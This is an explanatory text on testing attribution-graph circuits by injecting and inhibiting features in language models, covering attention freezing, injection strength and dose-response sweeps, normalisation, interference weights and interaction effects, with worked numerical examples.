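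Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answered "B". The attribution graph showed little more than information moving from the letter B to the answer, and did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. They later found three "correct answer" features that are active on the right option and, according to intervention experiments, play a crucial role. The team suspects that the choice depends on where the model attends, but stresses that much of its account is conjecture.

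If a researcher injected these "correct answer" features at 1865 with the attention patterns frozen, the final token would still attend mainly to option B, and the model would probably still answer "B". This would not be evidence against the features' role, because freezing attention would block the route through which they may work. To test for such a route, the researcher could repeat the injection and let the model recompute its attention. A large difference between the two runs would suggest that the features act partly by redirecting attention.

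Tracing such effects is harder than tracing the others. How strongly one token attends to another depends on pairs of features, one at each token, so the number of possible explanations grows with the square of the number of features. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability research, announced a circuit-tracing release that covers attention, including how attention patterns are computed.

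### Effects that are certain in advance

Some effects measured after an injection are almost entirely determined by the setup. With the attention patterns frozen and the MLP outputs in the range held at chosen values, the path from the injected feature to a later feature in the range is a series of fixed multiplications. In the numerical example, each unit of injected activation adds 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 to the later feature's pre-activation. The attribution graph would use the same two vectors to calculate the connection's strength, so the experiment cannot contradict the graph on this connection.

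Ameisen and colleagues write that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects of this kind. Confirmation is guaranteed if the intervention is at the layer where the target feature reads the residual stream. The later steps provide the real test, because the effect may not continue through them.

For example, a researcher might inject the "Oakland" features into the Dallas prompt to test a chain from "Oakland" to "California" to "say Sacramento". If the range ends where the "California" features read, their pre-activations will rise by the amount the graph implies, and a strong enough injection will activate them. This would happen even if the model didn't use the "California" features. But the "say Sacramento" features will activate, and the model will answer "Sacramento", only if its own later layers carry out the remaining steps.

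Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why effects after the intervention layer may differ from those in the graph. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, and an indirect effect, which passes through several features, may not exist in the original model. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and are not affected by these artefacts of the method. Many published diagrams show how each supernode changes after an edit, but only the supernodes that read after the intervention layer provide a test comparable to the output.

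### How well the graphs predict the effects of edits

Individual experiments such as the Dallas swap cannot show how often the graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues estimated this by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They used constrained patching over each feature's own layer and the next two, and measured how much later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The graphs were therefore a fairly good guide to which effects would be large.

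The team obtained the 0.72 by ablating active features, and there are good reasons not to apply it to injecting absent ones. Ablation removes something the model computed on the prompt, while injection adds something it did not. The team also divided each change by the target feature's original activation, which is impossible for a feature that was off. The figure therefore excludes features that switch on because of an edit, which are often the most interesting ones after an injection. The comparison also ignored whether each change was an increase or a decrease.

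*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) checked the direction of effects by comparing the strength of connections between autoencoder features with the results of 36,000 interventions, taken from 300 conversations and three types of autoencoder. The direction of the change matched in at least 95% of cases on every graph. But the study tested only the 40 strongest connections between layers in each graph, and each test covered a single step. The result is reassuring about direct effects, but the study did not test how well the graphs predict longer chains.

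In another test, which is relevant to longer chains, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects layer by layer. This is closer to an injection than the ablation test was, because inactive features could switch on in response. One layer after the edit, the effects in the two models had a normalised squared error of about 0.4 and a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

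The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, but their size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The team suspects normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales its residual stream in response to an edit, whereas the local replacement model keeps the scaling factors from the unedited run.

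Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem at odds with the success of their individual experiments. Part of the explanation may be that those experiments were easier tests. The researchers usually edited a whole supernode, checked whether the activity of other supernodes rose or fell, and used the intervention layer with the largest effect. A swap can produce the right state capital even if the graph is wrong about how strongly most features respond. So the graphs are more reliable for predicting which answer an injection will favour than how much each later feature will change.

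The design of cross-layer transcoders may cause some of the errors. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained them on a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoders could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits, which matched the toy model's behaviour but hid the steps it had taken. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case of this in a language model, in the Zagreb and Copenhagen example. The per-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction.

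This is a particular problem for injection experiments because, in constrained patching, the researcher adds everything the feature writes within the chosen range of layers. If a Copenhagen feature's later decoder vectors already contain information about Denmark, injecting the feature also injects the result of the step from city to country, and the model might answer "Denmark" without computing that step itself. Ending the range earlier leaves more of the computation to the model's own layers. Repeating the injection with per-layer transcoders shows whether the result depends on the cross-layer design.

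## Choosing the injection strength

The attribution graph for the original prompt doesn't give a value for the injected activation, so the researcher has to choose one. The feature's activation on the source prompt, a strength of 1, is often too weak to change the output. In their Dallas swap on Gemma-2-2B, Hanna and colleagues set the California features to 10 times their original value. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often inject absent features at activations well above the features' typical ones, and they call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc".

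If the injection is too weak, a correct hypothesis appears to fail. If it is too strong, the model may produce words associated with the feature regardless of the prompt, which is poor evidence about the circuit.

### Scales for measuring strength

Strength relative to the source prompt is easy to interpret. For a supernode, the researcher can multiply every member's source activation by the same factor, which preserves their relative activations. But the scale depends on a single prompt. If a California feature has an activation of 4 on the Oakland prompt and 8 on a prompt about Fresno, setting it to 16 is a strength of 4 relative to Oakland but 2 relative to Fresno.

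Injection strength can also be set as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation over a large dataset. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers clamped a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum. Asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model answered "Walk" before the feature was clamped and "Walk across the bridge" afterward.

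A feature's maximum activation over a dataset shows roughly where its natural range ends. If the California feature's maximum is 20, an activation of 12 is three times its Oakland value but still within that range, while 40 is well outside it. However, the maximum depends on the size of the dataset and may come from one odd passage.

A researcher can also compare the length of the injected vector with the length of the residual stream at that point, which helps when comparing models because absolute doses do not carry over. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that the lengths of steering vectors differed by three orders of magnitude between Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2 models of similar width. The longest vectors measured about 1,150 in Qwen-3 and 24 in Llama-3.2. Ameisen and colleagues note that the length of the residual stream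 also varies by layer, growing exponentially from the first to the last in many models.

The crossover strength is the smallest injection strength that changes the model's answer. It is measured in the experiment rather than chosen in advance. It can be compared between prompts, but it depends on both the injected feature and how strongly the model favoured its original answer.

Published strengths can be hard to compare because researchers define them differently. Ronge and colleagues describe multiplying the original output by a coefficient and adding the result to the original output, so a coefficient of 0 means no change and a coefficient of 2 would triple an active feature's contribution. Reporting the activation itself as well as the multiple avoids this ambiguity.

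### Running a dose-response sweep

In a dose-response sweep, the researcher repeats one injection at a series of strengths and records the output each time. The prompt, token position, range of layers and patching method stay the same. A first sweep might use strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, followed by more closely spaced values around any point where the answer changes. The researcher uses the run at 0 to check that the editing code doesn't itself change the output.

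A swap has two strengths, one for the inhibition and one for the injection. If the researcher raises both together, they can't tell which one changed the answer. It is clearer to fix the inhibition, measure its effect alone, and then vary the injection.

The most useful quantity to record is the difference between the logits of the new answer and the old one, because it can shift at strengths well below those that change the answer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) averages this difference over test prompts at each of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. It also reports the fraction of prompts on which steering moved the difference in the wrong direction, which an average can hide.

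The following invented example shows why the whole curve matters. On the Dallas prompt, suppose "Austin" has a logit of 10, "Sacramento" 4 and "California" 0, and ignore all other words. Each unit of strength of a California injection raises the logit of "Sacramento" by 1.5 and that of "California" by 2, and leaves "Austin" unchanged. The probabilities are then:

| Strength | Austin | Sacramento | California |
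|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 3.5% | 70.5% | 25.9% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| 12 | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

At strength 2, the injection has already halved the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento", from 6 to 3, even though the model still answers "Austin" 95% of the time. The difference reaches zero at strength 4, and from 4 to 8 "Sacramento" is the most likely answer, as the hypothesis predicts. Above 8, the model names the injected concept itself. A researcher who tried only strength 12 would wrongly conclude that the California features do not lead to California's capital.

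### Why the right answer can rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, showed that this rise and fall is typical in a simplified language model where each concept is a separate set of tokens. Their steering vector is the difference between the model's average internal states on texts with and without a concept. At strength *α*, the probability of a token *z* is proportional to

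*p*(*z*) × e^(*α* *M*(*z*))

Here *p*(*z*) is the token's original probability, and *M*(*z*) measures how much more likely the token is in texts with the concept than in texts without it.

A token's probability rises with strength as long as its *M* is above the average *M* of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average also rises with strength, because probability moves to tokens with a high *M*. Once the average exceeds a token's *M*, that token's probability starts to fall. Only the tokens with the highest *M* keep rising indefinitely. In the table, "Sacramento" peaks at about 72% between strengths 5 and 6.

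Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those of tokens within it. The total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as the strength increases. In tests on eleven language models, they found the same peaks for individual tokens and mostly S-shaped curves for concepts. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated.

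The strength at which a token peaks depends on the context, so a single strength for every prompt will be too low for some and too high for others. Ronge and colleagues saw similar variation when they steered Llama 3.1 8B with features from sparse autoencoders. They used a coefficient of 2 for a coffee feature, 10 for a sadness and regret feature, and 15 for a hypothetical statement feature. For a list feature, they used 15 on a prompt about photosynthesis but 5 on the open-ended prompt "Let us talk about". These are selected examples, not measured crossovers, but they give little support for using one strength for every feature and prompt.

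Steering also makes the model's predictions worse overall. In the simplified model, a small steering strength *α* raises the average prediction error, or cross-entropy, by about ½*Vα*², where *V* is the variance of *M* across likely tokens, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small *α* therefore roughly quadruples the increase in error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that makes the concept most prominent with an acceptable loss of prediction quality.

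The first step also suits circuit tests, but the second has the wrong goal. In the invented example, the most prominent sign of California is the word "California", while the predicted answer is "Sacramento". It makes more sense to find the lowest strength that produces the predicted answer, then see how much further the strength can be raised before the answer changes.

An injection strength that leaves the model undamaged isn't necessarily suitable. Anthropic researchers tested 29 features and found that steering coefficients between −5 and 5 did not significantly reduce scores on a general-knowledge benchmark. Ronge and colleagues point out that the scores may have held up because the features had little effect on the model. The benchmark results therefore don't establish which strengths produce the effects that the features' labels suggest.

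### The antonym-to-synonym swap in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues give one of the few crossover strengths available for an injection into Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompts again asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The team found features in the middle layers, at the final token, that are active just before the model gives an antonym. They found the corresponding synonym features at the same depth on an English source prompt, 'A synonym of "small" is "'.

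In each language, researchers inhibited the antonym features and injected the synonym features at 6 times their activation in the source prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The "say large" features became less active, as the hypothesis predicts, while features earlier in the circuit did not change.

The team calls the strength they chose, 6 times the source activation, "unnatural". The crossover came at a lower strength, about 4 times the source activation, and was similar in all three languages. The crossover value is more informative because it depends on how the model responded rather than on the researchers' choice.

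The agreement between languages supports the claim that they share the operation "find the antonym". If each language had its own mechanism, features taken from an English prompt would probably have needed a higher injection strength in French and Chinese, or would not have worked at all. But the agreement doesn't explain why the crossover is at 4 rather than 1, because any weakness in the shared features or the patching method would raise the required strength in all three languages.

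Some edits in the study may have been much stronger. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, cite it as an example of experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, and ask whether such edits produce internal states unlike the model's natural ones. They do not say which experiment used a factor of 15 or whether it injected or inhibited a feature, so the figure is not evidence of a typical strength for injecting absent features.

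### Why the natural strength may be too weak

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need large strengths because their experiments capture the proposed mechanisms "incompletely", even when the features play the expected roles. The three explanations below are inferences from the method's known limits, and their relative importance is uncertain.

One likely cause is that the researcher has injected only some of the features in a group. If the model normally represents California with ten equally important features and the researcher injects four, those four need 2.5 times their natural activation to supply the same total. Inhibition in the 18-layer research model offers a similar case. On the prompt that the model completes with the acronym "DAG", the group that promotes an "A" in second place contains one feature, while the group that promotes a "D" contains six. Inhibiting the single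 "A" feature at −1 times its original value had only a minor effect on the answer, but −5 times had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak effect partly to the group's small size and partly to the feature acting through another group.

Reconstruction error can have a similar effect. Some of what the model represents about California may not appear in any feature, so an injection cannot add it. In a swap, inhibiting the Texas features also leaves the reconstruction error in place, so any information about Texas in that error continues to support "Austin".

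Constrained patching also removes part of the feature's effect, because it leaves out whatever the feature would write to layers after the patched range and blocks some of the model's responses within it.

Small losses of this kind multiply. Suppose the model's natural representation of California pushes it towards "Sacramento" by 10 units. The features chosen for injection supply 60% of this push, and half of their contribution falls within the patched range. At strength 1, the injection supplies 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 units, so matching the natural push takes a strength of about 3.3. If leftover information about Texas cancels 2 units, the injection must supply 12 units, which takes a strength of 12 ÷ 3 = 4. The net push is then the same as on a natural prompt, but it comes from fewer features, each far more active than usual.

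Frozen attention may also have raised the crossover in the antonym case. Lindsey and colleagues found that the antonym features seem to influence the "large" features by changing where the model attends. If the team kept the attention patterns fixed during the swap, the injected synonym features could not have done the same and would have had to act through weaker connections.

### Normalisation and saturation

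The effect of an injection does not grow in proportion to its strength, because the model rescales the residual stream to a roughly standard length before each attention component and MLP reads it. Adding a long vector therefore also shrinks everything that was already in the stream.

Suppose the original residual stream has length 10 and the researcher adds a vector of length *b* at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum has length √(100 + *b*²). After the model rescales this sum to length 1, the injected component has length *b* ÷ √(100 + *b*²) and the original component has length 10 ÷ √(100 + *b*²).

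| Length of injected vector | Injected component | Original component |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Increasing the injection strength from 5 to 10 raises the injected component by more than half. Increasing it from 20 to 60 raises that component by only about a tenth, but reduces the original component by almost two thirds. At high strengths, then, further increases mainly erase the rest of the prompt's information.

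This is a problem for tests in which the injected feature has to work with the original prompt. To answer "Sacramento", the model needs both the injected information about California and the prompt's request for a capital. A step that depends on both signals would work best near the middle of the table. With an injection of length 60, little of the request remains, and the model might just produce words related to California.

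Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that if a vector is added at every token of a transformer with this kind of normalisation, the logits approach fixed values as the strength increases, and these values depend only on the vector and not on the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens in their experiments were words associated with the injected concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. Such outputs show which words the vector promotes, but no longer show how the model was answering the prompt.

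An injection at a single token is less extreme, because later layers can still use the information at the other tokens. But here too, a plateau in the dose-response curve may mean either that the next step in the circuit is fully active or only that normalisation has left little room for the injected component to grow.

The residual stream grows across layers, so an injection of the same length can saturate one layer and hardly affect another. An injected vector of length 20 gives a component of 0.89 in a stream of length 10, but only 0.20 in a stream of length 100. When an injection fails in a late layer, the researcher should check its relative length before concluding that the layer doesn't use the feature.

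### The usable range in concept-injection experiments

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected concept vectors rather than dictionary features. The experiments tested whether Claude models can notice a concept added to their internal state, and how the injection strength affects this. To obtain a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The strength is the number by which Lindsey multiplied the vector.

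Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success if the model answered coherently, reported a detection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. At low strengths, Claude Opus 4.1 typically reported nothing unusual. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the answer, an effect Lindsey calls "brain damage". With "vegetables" injected, for example, the model wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At still higher strengths, it often produced garbled text.

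Even with the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The best strength varied by concept, and the model missed some concepts at strengths that worked for others.

The best strength also depends on what the researcher measures. When Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions, the model mentioned the concept more often as the strength rose, but it successfully detected the concept most often at intermediate strengths. An injection can cause a mention just by promoting certain words, whereas detection also requires the model to keep following the question. Circuit tests are more like the detection task, so choosing the strength by counting mentions will tend to give one that is too high.

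Lindsey also tried vectors in random directions. They had no effect on detection until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. So the vector's direction mattered as well as its length. But a large enough random vector can produce some of the same behaviour, so effects that first appear at high strengths call for more caution.

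A model's sensitivity to a given injection strength can also change with its prompt and training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied that a concept had been injected, detecting only 0.3% of injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes work in which light additional training raised detection accuracy to as high as 95.5%.

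The injection had an effect despite the default denials. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into logits, as if it were the final layer. They found clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. A sweep that records only the final answer can therefore produce a flat curve even though the injection has activated the next step of a circuit. Recording the activations of later features at each strength helps to distinguish this case from one in which the injection had no effect.

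### What a high required dose suggests about the hypothesis

A high crossover strength does not refute a circuit hypothesis, because the feature group may be incomplete or the patching method may remove part of the effect. Researchers can test these explanations by adding related features, moving the intervention layer or letting the model recompute its attention. If the crossover strength then falls towards 1, it was originally high mainly because of the method.

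If the required strength stays high, the hypothesis becomes more doubtful. The injected feature may represent a slightly different concept from the one the circuit uses, which would fit the fact that Lindsey and colleagues needed stronger injections for places that are not U.S. states. The proposed step may also be on only one of several routes to the answer. In the Dallas swap, for example, the California features also have to overcome the shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin".

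How much a high injection strength matters also depends on the claim. A claim that a feature can change the output should state the strength used. For example, the synonym features can change the output at about 4 times their natural activation. For a claim about an intermediate step, the content of the new answer matters more, because strength alone would not readily explain why the model gave the right kind of word in three languages. Even so, strong injections are more likely to work through hidden pathways that the model does not use on natural inputs.

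A high injection strength is most problematic when testing the claim that a feature's absence explains the original output. That claim is about what the model would have done if the feature had been active naturally, so an effect that appears only at 6 times the natural level is weak evidence for it. A null result at strength 1 doesn't rule out the claim, because injecting part of a group of features is not the same as activating the whole group naturally.

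A low crossover is not always better evidence, because a "say Sacramento" feature may force the answer at a modest injection strength. Crossover strengths are more useful for comparing features with the same role, injected at the same token and over the same range of layers.

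## Interference between the injected feature and active ones

An injected feature shares the residual stream with the features already active on the prompt, and it can affect them through competition between concepts or through interference. Competition occurs in the Dallas example because the prompt supports Texas and the injection supports California, so later layers receive evidence for both states. The researcher intends this conflict, and the hypothesis predicts what should happen when California prevails over Texas. Interference is an unintended effect of overlapping directions. If a California feature's decoder vector points partly along the direction that a sheet music feature reads, the injection also changes that feature's activation, even though the two concepts are unrelated.

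Ameisen and colleagues give an example of competition that occurs without injection. When the 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". If a researcher injected football features here, competition between the two sports would be part of the proposed circuit, but a change in a feature for legal documents would not.

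A change in the answer to "Sacramento" doesn't confirm the hypothesis on its own, because an unrelated feature that happens to promote "Sacramento" would produce the same change.

### Virtual weights

The virtual weight between two features measures how strongly one pushes the other through the residual stream. To calculate it, a researcher adds up the first feature's decoder vectors for every layer it writes to before the second feature reads, then takes the inner product of this sum with the second feature's encoder vector:

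*V* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + …) · *e*

Suppose the first feature writes (0.6, 0.8) at one layer and (0.2, −0.4) at the next, and the second feature's encoder is (0.5, 0.5). The decoders sum to (0.8, 0.4), so *V* = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. Each unit of activation in the first feature raises the second feature's pre-activation by 0.6.

The virtual weight is the same on every prompt. It covers only the direct effect of one feature on another at a single token, and leaves out effects that pass through a third feature and information that attention carries to other tokens. Anyone with the dictionary can calculate it for any pair of features, including pairs that are never active together.

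### Connections that natural text never uses

Two features that never occur together can still have a large virtual weight, because superposition makes their directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that compressing features into fewer dimensions also compresses the connections between them. Some of the resulting connections are noise, and removing them would improve the model or at least not hurt it.

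Training does little to remove the overlap between two features that are never active together, such as one for Hebrew text and one for chess openings, because even a large weight between them causes no errors for training to correct. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model with two sets of 100 features, in which features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within each set, and some were very large and negative. They present their results as preliminary, but this one fits the explanation.

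Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of interference in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the model normally outweigh it, so it makes predictions only slightly worse. More generally, the size of a weight was a poor guide to its importance. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights in their expanded description of the model raised its prediction error by only 0.01 nats.

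Ameisen and colleagues looked for unused connections in their 18-layer model. They took 1,000 features that appear in graphs for addition prompts, calculated all their virtual weights to and from other features, and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest 0.0001% of positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together.

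A larger sample of text might have shown some of these pairs in use, so the team calls the evidence suggestive. Negative weights need more care, because a strong negative weight may be why two features never occur together.

Many of the largest virtual weights for a "say a game name" feature in the same model connected it to unrelated concepts. The connections became much easier to interpret when the team prioritised pairs of features that are often active together. This suits the study of natural behaviour, but an injection puts a feature into a context where it may never occur naturally, so the connections given low priority may be the ones that interfere.

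### How a larger dose switches on unrelated features

A normally unused connection can start to have an effect for two reasons. The original prompt may lack the features that usually cancel that effect, just as other paths cancel the push from "IN" to "utions". The injected activation may also be much higher than the feature ever reaches naturally, which turns a small push into a large one.

Suppose a California feature has an activation of 4 on the Oakland prompt. The researcher injects it into the Dallas prompt first at 4 and then at 24, which is a strength of 6. Two unrelated features each have a threshold of 1. One is inactive, with a pre-activation of 0 and a virtual weight of 0.1 from the California feature. The other is active at 1.5, with a virtual weight of −0.05. Their pre-activations are then:

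| Unrelated feature | No injection | Dose 4 | Dose 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive, weight 0.1 | 0 (off) | 0.4 (off) | 2.4 (on) |
| Active, weight −0.05 | 1.5 (on) | 1.3 (on) | 0.3 (off) |

At dose 4, the injection leaves the first feature off and slightly weakens the second. At dose 24, the first feature switches on and the second is lost. If the second feature represented the request for a capital, the model might fail to give one, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the hypothesis is false.

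The dose at which a feature crosses its threshold is

*a*\* = (*θ* − *h*) ÷ *V*

where *θ* is the feature's threshold, *h* its pre-activation without the injection, and *V* its virtual weight from the injected feature. The result is 10 for both features here: (1 − 0) ÷ 0.1 and (1 − 1.5) ÷ (−0.05). A dose below 10, or a strength below 2.5, would have avoided both problems.

A researcher can calculate this value for every feature before running the experiment to find the unrelated features with the lowest values. This takes little compute and helps predict interference, but the list will not be exact because virtual weights cover only the direct route and normalisation changes the size of every effect at high doses.

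### Why a swap differs from an injection alone

In a swap, inhibiting the original feature can change what the injection does. Suppose a "say Sacramento" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives +1.5 from the injected California features and −1 from the active Texas features. With the injection alone, its pre-activation is 0.5, so it stays off. Setting the Texas features to zero without the injection gives a pre-activation of 0, so it also stays off. With both edits, the pre-activation is 1.5 and the feature turns on.

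Measuring such an effect requires a two-by-two design with four runs: one with neither edit, one with each edit alone, and one with both. In the following invented results, the margin is the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Austin", so a positive margin means the model ranks "Sacramento" higher.

| Run | Margin |
|---|---|
| Neither edit | −5 |
| Inject California | −2 |
| Inhibit Texas | −3 |
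| Both | +2 |

The injection alone raises the margin by 3, and the inhibition alone raises it by 2. If the effects simply added up, both edits together would give −5 + 3 + 2 = 0, a tie. The actual margin is +2, so the interaction is +2. The general formula is

interaction = both − inject − inhibit + neither

which here is 2 − (−2) − (−3) + (−5) = 2. A researcher who ran only the original prompt and the swap would see a change of 7 and might credit all of it to California. Less than half came from the injection on its own.

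The interaction should be calculated from logits, because effects that are additive in logits can look like an interaction in probabilities. If the two edits together had given a margin of exactly 0, the logit interaction would be zero. Counting only these two words, the probability of "Sacramento" would rise from 0.7% to 11.9% with the injection alone, 4.7% with the inhibition alone and 50% with both. Adding the separate changes in probability predicts only 16%.

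A positive interaction also isn't enough to identify its cause. In the "say Sacramento" example, the interaction came from competition between two states, as intended. But the four numbers would be the same if it came from an unrelated feature that happened to promote "Sacramento" and crossed its threshold only with both edits.

Inhibition can cause interference too, especially at negative multiples. In the Dallas swap on Gemma-2-2B, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4. If one of those features had an activation of 5, it would fall to −20, a change of −25. If the virtual weight from it to an unrelated feature were −0.05, that feature's input would rise by 1.25, enough to cross a threshold of 1. Setting the Texas feature to zero would raise that input by only 0.25. Repeating the four runs with the Texas features set to zero therefore helps show whether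 the result depends on the negative multiple.

Constrained patching makes the interaction easier to locate. Apart from normalisation, the two edits add together within the patched range, so any substantial interaction must come from later layers.

### Interaction effects in activation patching

Most evidence on interactions comes from activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one component's activation with its value on another prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual measure of a component's importance includes an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. The paper calculates this interaction from four runs, much as in the two-by-two design. The runs vary whether the component's activation comes from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and which of the two prompts the rest of the model receives.

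They tested GPT-2 small, an early open model, on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, for example, the next word should be "Mary". In the corrupted prompts, no name was repeated. One attention head that copies the right name raised the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names by 2.575 when they put its clean activation into a corrupted run. But when they put its corrupted activation into a clean run, the difference fell by only 0.294. The interaction was −2.281, so the head's measured importance depended heavily on what the other components were doing. (Compensation by other components is one reason that this can happen.)

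Heads that detect repeated names showed the reverse pattern. Inserting their clean activations into a corrupted run had almost no effect, where other heads lacked the signals they normally combine with information about repeated names. Similarly, an injected feature may be part of the circuit but have little effect because it needs another feature that is inactive on the original prompt.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved that, when the later computation is smooth, the size of the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the patch moves the component's output, how far the change of prompt moves everything else, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later layers only added and rescaled their inputs, the interaction would be zero. For six heads in GPT-2 small, they found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far they moved the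 head's activation.

The same reasoning applies to a swap. If the researcher halves both edits, their separate effects should roughly halve, but a smooth interaction should fall to about a quarter. In the invented example, the separate effects would be 1.5 and 1 and the interaction 0.5, for a margin of −2. If the interaction instead vanishes abruptly at some dose, it probably depends on a feature crossing its threshold.

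Interactions can also reverse the effect of a whole group of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of the 26 heads in the published circuit for this task, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disabled. Researchers would not have predicted this from a test of those heads with the circuit intact.

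Some interactions are small. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied pairs of heads in the same GPT-2 circuit. In each pair, an earlier head helps steer attention away from the repeated name and a later one copies the remaining name. They set both heads' outputs directly and tested whether changing the earlier head's output changed the later head's effect on the answer. In a typical run, the average change was 2.62% of the effect's usual size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. In a follow-up on 24 new prompts, the interactions again stayed within preregistered limits.

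The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared one head with everything else in the model. Kadu and colleagues fixed the later head's output, which excluded any change in what that head computed. A swap with constrained patching resembles Kadu and colleagues' design, since the researcher fixes the activations of both features. But they moved each output at most 1.5 times the distance between its values on two real prompts, so their result is not good evidence that interactions stay small when a researcher injects a feature at 10 times its natural level.

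Their work also shows why researchers can't skip the run with both edits. They tried to predict the interactions by fitting a curve to runs in which they had patched only one head. The typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming no interaction.

### Several features at once

An injection often involves a whole supernode, whose features can interact with each other and with the original features. Five features have 26 possible interactions among pairs and larger groups, and ten have 1,013. Treating the supernode as one unit keeps the design to four runs, but it doesn't show how the features within the supernode interact.

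*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a summary measure that avoids testing every combination of features. Researchers keep random subsets of the features, record the model's behaviour, and fit the best prediction that sums the features' individual effects. The measure is the share of the variation in behaviour that this prediction misses, so a value of 0.05 means that individual effects explain 95% of the variation. A second version adds the effects of pairs, which shows how much of the remainder comes from interactions between two features.

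Features that do similar jobs tend to have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports this for a model trained on biological data. When researchers removed three features at once, 94.1% of the significant effects on later features were smaller than that sum, and only 0.14% were larger. The experiment covered eight sets of three features and removed features instead of injecting them, but it suggests that doubling the number of features in a supernode may not double its effect.

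When two steering vectors are added, the angle between them affects how strongly the model is pushed in each direction. In *ORBIT* (2026), the steering vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, while those for a casual tone and an empathetic tone had a cosine similarity of 0.46. If the vectors have equal length, adding the first pair leaves each direction with only 55% of its intended push because the vectors partly cancel, and adding the second pair gives each direction 146%. The same arithmetic applies to the decoder vectors of injected features, so a researcher can check for this interference before the experiment.

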